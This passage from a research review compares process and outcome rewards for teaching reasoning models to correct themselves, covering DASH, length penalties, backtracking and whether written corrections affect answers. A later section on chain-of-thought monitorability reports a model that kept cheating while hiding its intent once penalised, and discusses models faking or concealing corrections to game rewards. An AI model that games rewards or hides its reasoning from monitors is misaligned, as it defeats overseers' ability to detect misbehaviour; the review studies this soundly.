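Counting only the rollouts saved overstates the computation saved, because a reward model has to read every rollout. PROGRS used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues say that their efficiency figures do not fully include the computation used to run the reward model, and that training can take substantially more computation than with an outcome reward alone.

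A reward model can read a finished text in one pass, which takes much less time than writing the text token by token. However, *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that scoring individual steps may take several passes. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues say in one place that PROGRS adds a pass for every step, and in another that a single pass gives the same scores.

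As a rough estimate, assume that one pass over a token takes one unit of compute per billion parameters, and that a training update takes as much compute as three passes. For each token, the small model then uses 1.5 units to generate it and 4.5 to train on it, and the reward model uses 7 to process it.

| Training | Rollouts per question | Estimated cost | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
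| Outcome reward | 8 | 48 | 30.7 |
| Outcome reward | 16 | 96 | 31.5 |
| PROGRS | 4 | 52 | 34.4 |
| PROGRS | 8 | 104 | 35.6 |

By this estimate, PROGRS with 4 rollouts uses about as much compute as the outcome reward with 8 and scores 3.7 points higher. If the reward model reread the solution from the beginning after each of 15 steps, the compute for PROGRS with 4 rollouts would rise from 52 to about 250, far more than the outcome reward would need.

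The reward model adds proportionally less to training cost when the model being trained is larger. It adds a quarter with a 7-billion-parameter model, but PROGRS also gained less with that model. PROGRS averaged about 42% with 8 rollouts and 37% with 4, while the stronger outcome-only baseline averaged nearly 43%.

These figures exclude the compute needed to build the reward model, because PROGRS used an existing one. To label one 15-step solution by sampling eight continuations from each step, a developer has to generate 120 partial solutions, which contain nearly as much text as 60 full solutions. The judge that Fan and colleagues trained on outcome labels avoids this sampling and so takes little compute to train, but it takes a lot to run because it has to write out its reasoning for every rollout.

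### Learning curves

Several studies report faster learning with step-level rewards. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trained models to act over several turns. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, its method matched the final score of an outcome-only baseline after 105 training steps, about half as many as the baseline needed. Comparing the number of training steps leaves out the extra computation that step-level rewards require.

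*Back on Track* (2026) compared training methods for diffusion language models, which refine a whole response over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Process rewards made each training step slower, most of all on programming tasks, where computing them meant running code. Even on those tasks, the model trained with process rewards reached a higher reward in less total time on the same hardware, including the time spent computing the rewards. These results measure reward during training, which can rise without a matching rise in accuracy on new problems.

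In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which trained models to analyse data, the outcome-only run stopped improving after 200 steps. Its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's word choices are, fell to about 0.12. With process rewards, entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept rising. More training would not have closed this gap, but a setting that kept the outcome-only model's responses varied might have.

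None of these experiments isolates a reward for repairing errors. They show only that more detailed feedback can speed up training.

Researchers also disagree about whether outcome rewards necessarily require more data than step labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) argues from theory that learning from outcomes is not inherently harder. A step's advantage is how much better it is than the model's average continuation from the same point. The paper also proves that this advantage can serve as an optimal process reward, whereas the expected reward after the step can mislead.

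Suppose the chance of a right answer to the baker problem is 0.8 before the slip, 0.3 after it and 0.9 after the repair. The slip then has an advantage of −0.5 and the repair +0.6, so the repair is rewarded, but making an error in order to fix it gains only 0.1 in total. If the reward for each step were instead the chance itself, three further checks at 0.95 would add 2.85 without changing the answer, and a model trained on that reward would learn to write longer responses.

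### Credit for text after a candidate answer

In the reasoning models that Kang and colleagues measured, the text after the first candidate answer took up between a sixth and almost half of the tokens. *Know When to Stop* presents DASH, a method that rewards or penalises this text according to whether it helped. DASH needs no reward model, because a program finds the candidate answers by matching phrases such as "the answer is" and compares each one with the known answer.

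DASH divides a response at its candidate answers and replaces GRPO's single advantage with one for each segment:

- A segment that ends in a right candidate gets a positive advantage. If the model confirms the same right answer again and again, each confirmation earns less than the one before, down to a minimum.
- A segment that ends in a wrong candidate gets a negative advantage, which grows to as much as three times its initial size as the segment goes on.
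- The text before the first candidate gets the usual advantage if the final answer is right. If the model found the right answer and then lost it, this text gets a small positive advantage. If the model never found the right answer, it gets none.

DASH also gives a higher reward to a response that reaches the right answer and then abandons it than to one that never reaches it. The sooner the response ends after abandoning the answer, the higher the reward.

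The table applies these rules to responses to the baker problem, where 19 is right.

| Candidates in order | GRPO | DASH |
|---|---|---|
| 18, 19 | All text + | + up to 18, + from 18 to 19 |
| 19, 18 | All text − | Small + up to 19, − from 19 to 18 |
| 18, 19, 18 | All text − | Small + up to 18, + from 18 to 19, − from 19 to 18 |
| 18, 17, 19 | All text + | + up to 18, − from 18 to 17, + from 17 to 19 |

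In the third row, DASH reinforces the repair from 18 to 19 even though the response ends in a wrong answer. In the first row, the slip that led to 18 still receives as much reward as its repair. DASH also removes some of the pressure against first errors, because a response that gives 18 and stops no longer lowers the probability of the slip.

Researchers at Capital One trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model, which could already reason at length, on 16,500 mathematics problems with 16 rollouts per problem. They compared DASH with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, the version of GRPO that removes the length bias.

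| Training | OlympiadBench (%) | MinervaMath (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 55.1 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 55.7 |
| GRPO | 67.3 | 53.3 | 61.8 | 45.4 | 57.0 |
| GRPO with DASH | 68.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 57.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | 66.7 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.1 |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 67.6 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 59.5 |

DASH added 0.5 points to GRPO and 1.3 to Dr. GRPO. The researchers report that DASH had the best accuracy on AIME 2025, 4.7 points above the untrained model, but their results show a gain of at most 1.4 points, and Dr. GRPO without DASH did best. DASH's gain over GRPO was larger on two other models, at 1.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 4.1 for a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model. The researchers did not test Dr. GRPO on those two.

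DASH left answer length almost unchanged, with the average changing by 0.03% under Dr. GRPO. Phrases for abandoning an approach, such as "let me try another", fell by 41%, and phrases for noting a contradiction, such as "that's not possible", rose by 13%. These are keyword counts, but the paper also measured how often responses containing a wrong candidate answer ended in a right one, and reports that DASH often raised this rate on AIME.

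When the researchers removed the extra reward for having found the right answer, GRPO with DASH averaged 54.6%, below both plain GRPO and the untrained model. Dividing credit among segments alone therefore did not improve accuracy.

### Suppressing reflections that only affirm

A developer can also remove reflection without training. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, define a self-affirmation reflection as a redundant reflection that affirms earlier text, often after correct steps. This category resembles confirmatory reflection but includes rechecks that come before any candidate answer.

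Liu, Shen and colleagues used a language model to classify the reflections in 500 responses, and it agreed with their own labels about 81% of the time. Models gave a lower probability to the first word of a self-affirmation reflection than to the first word of other reflections, which suggests that the choice between reflecting and moving on was close. The researchers therefore set the probability of "wait" to zero whenever it fell below a chosen threshold. The model can still begin a reflection with another word.

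The tests covered five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics problems. With a threshold of 0.9, which removes all but the most confident uses of "wait", the models wrote 8 to 19% fewer tokens and average accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The loss was larger on the hardest set, AIME 2024, where accuracy fell in all five models, by 1.6 to 4.1 points. Each score is based on 240 responses, so any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain all five.

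With a threshold of 0.3, accuracy on AIME rose in three models and fell in two, but token use fell by only 0.6 to 6.5%. The paper's headline savings use thresholds of 0.9 for two of the models and 0.7 for the other three, chosen from the same results. The reflections this method can safely remove seem to make up a small share of the text.

### Outcome reward with a length penalty

The simplest way to shorten answers is to reward long ones less. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual form, in which a correct response of L tokens earns 1 − γL, where γ is a small constant, and a wrong one earns 0. The penalty per token is the same whether a check repairs an error or repeats the answer.

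A flat penalty per token can remove useful checks on hard questions, because these checks are long and seldom succeed. Suppose γ is 0.00002, so that 10,000 tokens incur a penalty of 0.2, and suppose the checks never turn a right answer into a wrong one. The repair rates below roughly match those that Kang and colleagues found on MATH500 and AIME 2025.

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
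| Length of draft (tokens) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Length of check (tokens) | 300 | 3,500 |
| Accuracy without and with the check | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.50, 0.525 |
| Expected reward without the check | 0.882 | 0.400 |
| Expected reward with the check | 0.916 | 0.383 |

The check raises accuracy on both questions, so an outcome reward alone would favour it. With the penalty, checking still increases the model's reward on the easy question but reduces it on the hard one. *Think Dense, Not Long* calls this kind of problem a difficulty-penalty mismatch.

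Liu, Shen and colleagues measured the drawbacks of a length penalty by testing EfficientReasoning, an existing method that gives longer correct answers a smaller reward, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They also trained versions that suppressed some low-probability uses of "wait" in the training rollouts. They averaged accuracy and answer length over AIME 2024, MATH500 and GSM8K.

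| Strength of penalty | Accuracy, penalty only (%) | Tokens | Accuracy, with suppression (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 7,211 | – | – |
| 0.05 | 66.6 | 4,293 | 65.7 | 3,613 |
| 0.1 | 65.0 | 5,117 | 63.6 | 3,595 |
| 0.2 | 64.2 | 4,240 | 62.4 | 3,316 |
| 0.4 | 55.9 | 3,592 | 61.1 | 3,022 |

The mildest penalty cut answer length by 40% and raised accuracy by 3.4 points, with nearly all of the gain on the easy GSM8K problems. The strongest penalty halved the length but lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Combining suppression with the mildest penalty shortened answers as much as the strongest penalty did, but accuracy was almost ten points higher, so accuracy depends on how a method shortens answers as well as on how much.

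The strongest penalty lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on AIME, the hardest test, compared with 7.8 on GSM8K and 11.8 on MATH500. The model solved few AIME problems to begin with, so its accuracy there could not fall far. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found in Qwen3 models that length affects accuracy mainly on questions the model solves between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. On these questions, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct responses and fell when responses were much shorter or longer. Shortening answers therefore puts at risk the questions that a particular model finds hard but can sometimes solve.

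*Know When to Stop* provides more direct evidence about recovery. It added a bonus to GRPO that gave 0.2 for the shortest correct response in a group and less for longer ones. Average accuracy matched that of plain GRPO, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 61.8% to 58.5%, below that of the untrained model. The researchers attribute the drop to a weaker ability to correct wrong candidates. On AIME 2025, the bonus barely changed accuracy.

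Some length penalties are designed to protect long right answers. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs. Subtracting a penalty from 1 can leave a long right answer with little more reward than a wrong one, so the paper adds a length term to 1 instead, which keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers well apart. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) weakens the penalty for right answers to hard questions by multiplying it by the share of rollouts that solved the question, raised to a constant power. If that power is 1 and two of 16 rollouts succeed, a right answer receives an eighth of the full penalty. This penalty applies only near the maximum length, so it does little to discourage short, useless checks.

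### Backtracking or starting again

All these methods are meant to make the model correct itself within one response, but it could instead make several short, independent attempts. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on Countdown and Sudoku, using the same amount of compute for each.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. For each game, one model learned to backtrack by training on the full record of a search program, including its dead ends, and another trained only on the correct path. At test time, the backtracking model wrote one response of up to 4,096 tokens, while the other made many attempts and was counted as successful if any of them was right.

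One long response takes more compute than several short ones with the same total number of tokens, because the model must process all the earlier tokens in a response to generate each new one. By the paper's formula, one response of 4,096 tokens from the Countdown model takes about 40% more compute than eight responses of 512 tokens.

With equal compute, independent attempts did better on Countdown and backtracking did better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the depth of the search. A Countdown game with four numbers takes three operations, so a failed attempt wastes little work. A hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells, and starting again throws away every cell the model has filled correctly. When Qin and colleagues chained two Countdown games together, the advantage of independent attempts shrank and sometimes reversed. When they started the Sudoku puzzles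 with ten more cells filled in, the advantage of backtracking shrank for the 38-million-parameter model, but results for a smaller model were unclear.

The backtracking model also copied the faults of its examples. The search program that produced them solved 57% of the Countdown games, and larger backtracking models did no better than small ones, although larger direct models did. Qin and colleagues then shortened the examples by leaving out the last step of each search, so the model had to work out that step without writing it down. Much of the written backtracking turned out to be unnecessary. The new model solved 124 of 200 test games, compared with 102 for the original, and did about as well as the direct model with equal compute.

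Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward changed the two Countdown models differently. The backtracking model solved about half of the test games before this training and nearly 70% after it, more than the program it had learned from. Its search also stopped following that program closely. The training used only games the model had already seen, so the gain came from better search.

Training raised the share of games the direct model got right on its first attempt to about 42%, but it also made the model's attempts so alike that further independent attempts added little.

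Sampling independent attempts also requires a way to pick out the right one. A program can check each attempt in Countdown, but a user with an ordinary mathematics question usually has no such check. When Qin and colleagues instead took the most common answer, the direct model did little better than with a single attempt, partly because a Countdown game can have several right solutions. Kumar and colleagues also took the most common answer, on MATH problems, and found that revising solutions worked better than sampling more of them, but they had trained their model specifically to revise.

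## Whether written corrections reflect the model's reasoning

A long response takes more compute to produce, but this may be worthwhile if the response shows a reader how the model found and fixed a mistake. A written correction does not guarantee this, because the model may have settled on its answer before writing the correction, or it may write a correct check and then ignore it. Researchers discuss both problems using the term "faithfulness", which they apply to three different properties.

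### Sound steps, causal steps and honest accounts

A step is sound if it is correct, and causal if changing it would tend to change the answer. A written account is honest if it does not mislead a reader about whether the steps are sound or what led to the answer.

A response can have any of these properties without the others, as four possible responses to the baker problem show.

| Response | Sound | Causal | Honest |
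|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 54, finds the slip and divides the corrected 57 by 3 | Yes, after the repair | Yes | Yes |
| Copies 19 from a hint in the question, then writes a correct derivation without mentioning the hint | Yes | No | No |
| States that it already has the answer, 19, then adds a check | Yes | No | Yes |
| Writes 54, never notices the slip and answers 18 | No | Yes | Yes |

*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier experiments in which researchers planted hints and models relied on them without saying so.

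Each property needs its own test. A person or program can check soundness by reading the text. To test whether a step is causal, a researcher has to change it and see whether the answer changes. To test honesty, the researcher has to know what influenced the answer, for example because they planted the hint.

Many studies of recovery don't test whether written corrections reflect the model's reasoning. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro say a model has an "aha moment" on a problem when its earlier checkpoints failed on the problem and rarely changed strategy, and the current checkpoint is right more often when it changes strategy than it is overall. They found these moments to be extremely rare. Even when one occurs, it shows only that changing strategy is correlated with being right.

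### The case for rewarding steps

Rewarding only the final answer reinforces faulty steps whenever they lead to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues found more such steps after this kind of training than after process-based training.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested a remedy on models they trained from scratch, because nobody knows exactly what an ordinary base model saw in pretraining. Each model had 100 million parameters and was trained on artificial word problems. A program generated each problem from a graph in which every node is a quantity and every arrow links a quantity to one that depends on it. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. For the reward experiments, they pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, trained it further with GRPO on problems with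 11 to 14, and tested it on problems with up to 20.

Because the correct graph is known, a program can check the reasoning as well as the answer. It turns the model's solution into a graph and compares each required quantity, its dependencies and its value with the original. The process score, R_pv, is the share of quantities that match. The researchers combined it with the outcome reward, R_out:

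R = αR_out + (1 − α)R_pv

In a stricter version, a right answer earned a reward only if every step matched. The table applies these rules to the baker problem, whose three required quantities are 84, 57 and 19.

| Values in the solution | Outcome reward | Mixed reward, α = 0.2 | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84, 57, 19 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 84, 54, 19 (two errors cancel) | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 84, 57, 18 (wrong division) | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |

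Adding process information raised single-attempt accuracy by 4 to 5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The mixture with α = 0.2 gave the best balance between right answers and consistent steps, and the strict reward also helped substantially. The trained models made fewer structural errors, which the researchers describe as greater reasoning fidelity.

Fidelity here means that the written steps are sound. The researchers measured it with the same comparison that supplied the reward, which gave a model trained on that comparison an advantage. Their accuracy figure also requires every step to match, so part of the gain may come from responses that already had the right answer and now had the right steps too. The test doesn't show that the answer depended on the steps, because a model could find 19 some other way and write out a matching derivation. The researchers recommend step rewards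 only where there is high-quality supervision, and few real problems come with a complete graph.

The experiment did not measure whether the model repaired its errors. If a solution gave 54 and later 57 for the same quantity, its score would depend on which value the program kept.

Another experiment with the same models gives clear evidence that reinforcement learning depends on what pretraining included. Most pretraining problems shared one kind of story, and a small share used a second kind and needed only two operations. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO on both kinds, with up to 20 operations. The models did not learn to solve the second kind when it had made up none or 0.1% of pretraining, but at 1% they generalised even to the hardest problems. This fits the Countdown experiments of Gandhi and colleagues, in which training increased backtracking only in models that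 already did some, although story types are different from habits of correction.

### Corrections that have no effect on the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues tested whether individual reasoning steps causally affect the final answer in eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. They cut a response off after a given step and added the words "The final result is" so that the model answered at once. They recorded the probability of the answer the model had reached with its full reasoning. Then they made small random changes to the numbers in the step, in all the text before it, or in both, and recorded the probability again.

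A step's necessity is the drop in probability when its numbers change and the earlier text stays intact. Its sufficiency is the same drop when the earlier text has been altered too. The True-Thinking Score averages the sizes of the two effects:

score = ½(|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

The researchers call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. The table shows made-up probabilities of the answer 19 for two steps in the baker problem. One is the repair at step 4, and the other is a further check written after the model has reached 19.

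| Earlier text | Step | Repair: "84 − 27 = 57" | Further check: "19 × 3 = 57" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0.95 | 0.990 |
| Intact | Altered | 0.55 | 0.990 |
| Altered | Intact | 0.80 | 0.304 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.10 | 0.300 |
| **Score** | | **0.55** | **0.002** |

On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, the researchers altered numbers in the earlier text and left a correct check in place. The model still followed the altered numbers to a wrong answer, so the written correction had no effect.

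The researchers could make models use some of these decorative checks. They took the average difference between a model's internal activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps, and added it to the activations while the model processed a decorative check. At best, this corrected the answer in about 51% of cases where the model had ignored a correct check and answered wrongly.

The test could make steps look more decorative than they are. The score measures a step's effect on an answer given immediately after it, so "6 × 14 = 84" could score low even though every later line uses it. Later steps did score higher on average. A check that finds no error will also score low, even if it would have caught one.

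Low necessity can even be a sign of good recovery. If a model reads an altered number in otherwise sound reasoning and still answers correctly, it may have noticed that the number was wrong. Zhao, Sun and colleagues suggest that their score might serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, but such a reward would favour models that follow their text even when it contains errors.

Still, the score identifies text that a model can do without. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning on MATH largely preserved its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The researchers also fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 shortened responses. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average response length fell from 732 to 488 tokens. This is a cut of one third, although the paper reports 66%.

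#### What a useful reflection contains

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied the content of reflections by sorting 277,534 reasoning steps, nearly all from DeepSeek-R1, into 17 categories. A language model did most of the labelling. Four of the categories cover reflection: checking work for errors, explaining why an attempt failed, considering what would have happened otherwise, and changing strategy.

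Most reflections only checked the work, and those that followed a first answer almost never corrected it. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by changing their format. The researchers describe a rarer kind of success on a geometry problem. The model calculates a triangle's area as 81, although the problem states that one part of the triangle has an area of 288. It works out that its coordinates came from code for drawing the figure, which was not to scale, and starts again.

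To test whether fuller reflection helps, the researchers took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or another reasoning model, QwQ, had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each response off after the first wrong answer, then used instructions and worked examples to have the model explain the failure, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The model reached the right answer in 43 of them.

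This shows that the answer can change when the model writes a different kind of reflection, but 43 of 62 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Some of the models would have succeeded on a fresh attempt, and asking a model to explain a failure lets it know that it has failed. EDGE-GRPO's short prompts rarely fixed more than one wrong answer in ten, but that study used other models and questions. Chen, Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment does not isolate the effect of each kind of reflection.

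Rewarding only the final answer doesn't test whether a model's explanations give the real causes of its errors. A model can attribute an error to something that didn't cause it, and Weatherhead and colleagues found that models often explained a failure and then repeated it.

In a separate check on ten questions, Chen, Wu and colleagues replaced a step with an incompatible one and had the model rewrite everything that followed. This shows how a step affects later steps, which asking for an immediate answer does not. They scored how necessary and sufficient each step was on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rose from 0.41 for the original reasoning to 0.88 after they pruned the steps that mattered least. The sample is small, but the result supports the view that much of the text is dispensable.

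### Backtracking without words

If models can write corrections that do nothing, they might also correct themselves without writing anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that does extra computation without producing text by passing its internal state through the same four layers repeatedly. Its developers varied the number of passes at random during training, so its final layers can turn the state after any pass into an answer. This let Cui and Ye watch the favoured answer change from one pass to the next.

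The researchers wrote 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each and ran the model for 30 passes, with the options in 25 different orders. They counted a backtrack when one answer led for at least three passes in a row, and another answer later did the same and was still ahead at the end. For example, when asked how starfish are classified, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

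When the wrong options were plausible, the model backtracked in 32% of instances, and 52% of the backtracks ended on the right answer. In 72% of them, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but their breakdown lists only the three wrong options, so a third is the fairer baseline.

Those three shares add up to 100%, so either the model never abandoned a right answer or the breakdown leaves such cases out. If it leaves them out, it doesn't show how often backtracking did harm. Cui and Ye also report that instances with a backtrack were 34% more accurate than those without, and conclude that the model is more accurate because it revises. The comparison does not establish this, because the two groups may contain different questions. Comparing the answers before and after each backtrack would be a better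 test.

The amount of search also depended on the question. With plausible wrong options, the model took 54% more passes to settle than with obviously unrelated ones. (The paper's abstract describes this as a 54% reduction for the easier version, but the reduction is about 35%.)

Cui and Ye's study bears on what written corrections mean, but it is not evidence about what outcome rewards teach, because they describe no reward for right answers or for backtracking in Huginn's training. If an answer can change inside a model, the model's written reasoning might describe a correction after it has happened, or leave it out. Cui and Ye suggest that unfaithful reasoning may be an incomplete account of a structured search. This is a conjecture, since Huginn writes no reasoning to compare with its internal state, and the readings of that state show which answer is ahead but not why.

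### The case against grading visible reasoning

The main objection to step rewards is that a model may learn to write what the grader rewards, even if the text doesn't describe how it reached the answer. This objection comes mostly from researchers who read models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour. They want that reasoning to be monitorable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

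An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so the model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look good. The reasoning may therefore reveal things that the final output would not. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the example of an intention to misbehave, which training may explicitly discourage a model from showing in its output. A grader that reads the reasoning would discourage the model from showing that intention there too.

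Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on tasks in which it could cheat, and lowered its reward when a second model found an intention to cheat in its reasoning (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). After enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

Baker and colleagues penalised the model for admitting something, whereas a step reward in mathematics penalises it for getting a step wrong. The model can avoid that penalty honestly, by calculating correctly.

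The way a reward treats a repaired error can still affect the model's honesty. The rewards of Palandye and colleagues and of PROGRS both give a repaired solution less credit than one without errors. This favours responses in which no error appears, which the model might achieve by making fewer errors or by correcting them internally and writing only the clean version. If a reward instead gave a crude bonus for each visible repair, the model might write an error that played no part in its reasoning and then correct it. Hiding corrections or inventing them could make the written solution a misleading account of the model's reasoning, even if the steps are sound.

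#### OpenAI's rule for graders

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for the safety documentation it thinks developers should need before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring. This recommendation does not establish that every past run followed it.

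OpenAI had in fact broken this rule by accident. In some of the training for its released models, the graders could read the reasoning. The company found no clear reduction in monitorability, but could not exclude effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. (CoT is short for chain of thought, a common name for written reasoning.)

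The accidental grading and the experiment by Baker and colleagues may differ mainly in how strongly they rewarded particular text. Baker and colleagues deliberately targeted the reasoning, while a grader that happens to see it may give it little weight. The evidence therefore suggests that a little grading of reasoning can be harmless, but doesn't show how much is safe.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning at current frontier scales does not appear to degrade monitorability meaningfully, and that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. These tests measure whether a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its text, so they would not detect a written recheck of a sum that has no effect on that behaviour.

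### Whether a reward computed from answers avoids the objection

A recovery-aware reward does not have to grade reasoning. The methods described earlier differ in how much of the response they read.

| Method | What determines the reward |
|---|---|
| SCoRe | Whether each of two answers is right |
| ReflexiCoder | The test results of each version of a program, and the response's format |
| DASH | Whether each candidate answer inside the reasoning is right |
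| RefGRPO | Whether the answer is right, and whether the model's verdict on it is correct |
| RSP | The score of every step, when all rollouts fail |

SCoRe largely avoids the objection, because the reasoning affects the reward only by changing an answer. The model gains nothing by phrasing a correction to please a grader.

However, a reward computed from answers can still encourage a false account. If a model got its first answer wrong on purpose to earn an improvement bonus, its written correction would describe a discovery that never happened, even though no grader read the reasoning. SCoRe removes this incentive by giving separate credit for each answer. ReflexiCoder does not, but its first programs still improved, so the incentive was evidently weaker than the reward for getting them right.

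DASH is a less clear case because the candidate answers it scores are part of the reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty for a wrong candidate by making fewer errors, by wording its candidates so that the program misses them, or by not stating them until it is sure. DASH made phrases such as "let me try another" less common, which is consistent with all three.

RefGRPO checks the model's verdict on its own answer against the facts, so the reward supports honesty about whether the answer is correct. The bonus covers only the verdict, and a model can judge its answer correctly while giving a false explanation of how it reached that answer.

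Rewarding only the final answer also gives a model limited incentive to base its answers on its written corrections. When the draft answer is wrong and the check is right, a model that uses the check gets more reward than one that ignores it, so training favours using it. But when the draft is already right, a check that doesn't affect the answer gets the same reward as one that does, so training doesn't discourage the model from writing corrections that do nothing.

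Researchers could test directly whether this is enough to make corrections affect the model's answers more. They could train three copies of one model, one with an outcome reward, one with an answer-based recovery reward and one with a step reward, then alter the numbers in each copy's corrections. If a reward had taught a model to use its corrections, its answers should change more often when the corrections do, particularly when the rest of the text points to a wrong answer.

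## What the comparisons can and cannot show

Most of the studies described so far changed more than the reward. The table lists eight direct comparisons between training methods, or arms. "One score" means that the researchers report a single accuracy figure per arm and don't indicate how much it would vary if they repeated the training.

| Study and arms | Same model and data | Supervised stage before reinforcement learning | Reward scale | Answering budget | Training runs per arm | Recovery measured |
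|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues: SCoRe with and without its bonus | Yes | None | Differs | Same, two answers | One score | Yes, on request |
| Ma and colleagues: outcome-level and process-level | Yes | Same | Same, +1 or −1 | Same, model decides when to stop | One score | Yes |
| Li and colleagues: ScRPO and outcome-only | Yes | None added | Similar | Same, one answer | One score | Yes, when told of the error |
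| Jiang and colleagues: ReflexiCoder and pass-or-fail | Yes | None | Differs | Same in single-attempt tests | One score | Only accuracy with and without a review |
| Zhu: RefGRPO and outcome-only | Yes | None | Nearly the same | Same, up to six turns | One score | Noticing only |
| Gan and colleagues: RSP, RSP without repair, outcome-only | Yes | None | Differs when all rollouts fail | Same | One score | No |
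| Palandye and colleagues: process, outcome and mixtures | Yes | None | Same, 0 to 1 | Same limit, different lengths | One | No |
| Rezaei Ravari and colleagues: PROGRS and outcome-only | Yes | None | Differs | Same limit | Ten, of an unclear kind | No |

The models compared within each study started from the same base model and trained on the same problems, so neither the base model nor the problems can explain the gaps in their results. Gan and colleagues isolated the effect of giving credit for repairs but did not measure recovery. Kumar and colleagues measured recovery, but when they removed their bonus, they also changed how much the second answer counted.

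### Extra information in labels and demonstrations

A step reward often contains information that an outcome reward does not. The process arm of Palandye and colleagues may have done better because its reward used the intermediate results in the reference solutions. If so, a developer without worked solutions could not repeat the result.

The extra information is harder to see in RSP. Gan and colleagues used outcome-labelled solutions that a 72-billion-parameter reward model had ranked and filtered. The accuracy of their RSP-trained model depended on how many of these solutions they used. With equal numbers of outcome-labelled and human-labelled solutions, the model scored about 63.2%, barely above the outcome-only arm's 63.0%. With nine outcome-labelled solutions for every human-labelled one, it scored about 65.8%.

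Demonstrations can also teach a model to correct itself, a habit that may later be credited to the reward. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted correction markers such as "wait" and "hold on" in fine-tuning datasets. The median example contained none in the five ordinary instruction datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large datasets of responses written by reasoning models. A model fine-tuned on reasoning models' responses starts reinforcement learning already making far more corrections, which the reward can then reinforce. Ma and colleagues gave both of their arms the same demonstrations, so the demonstrations can't explain a difference between those arms, but they could explain a difference from another team's outcome-only model.

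### Denser feedback and larger updates

RSP also updates the model when every rollout fails, so its gain could come from learning on more questions, regardless of how repairs are scored.

Gan and colleagues' results suggest that extra feedback alone is not enough. They trained the same model with six other reward models, used in the same way, and only two did better than the outcome reward, by at most 0.3 points. RSP without its repair term also beat the outcome reward by only 0.2 points. This is the best evidence in the table that crediting repairs matters, but it depends on a gap of 2.2 points between single scores.

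One of the six was a version of the first-error model from Zhang, Shan and colleagues. It scored 1.9 points below the outcome reward, although the original had beaten an outcome reward by 4.8 points. The two experiments used different base models, and Gan and colleagues applied the model's scores only when every rollout failed. If such differences can reverse a result, an effect of 2.2 points measured in one setting may not hold in another.

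Differences in reward size can make a comparison misleading too. Removing SCoRe's bonus for improvement also cuts the average weight on the second answer to an eleventh. A run without the bonus that multiplied the second answer's reward by 11 would separate the two effects.

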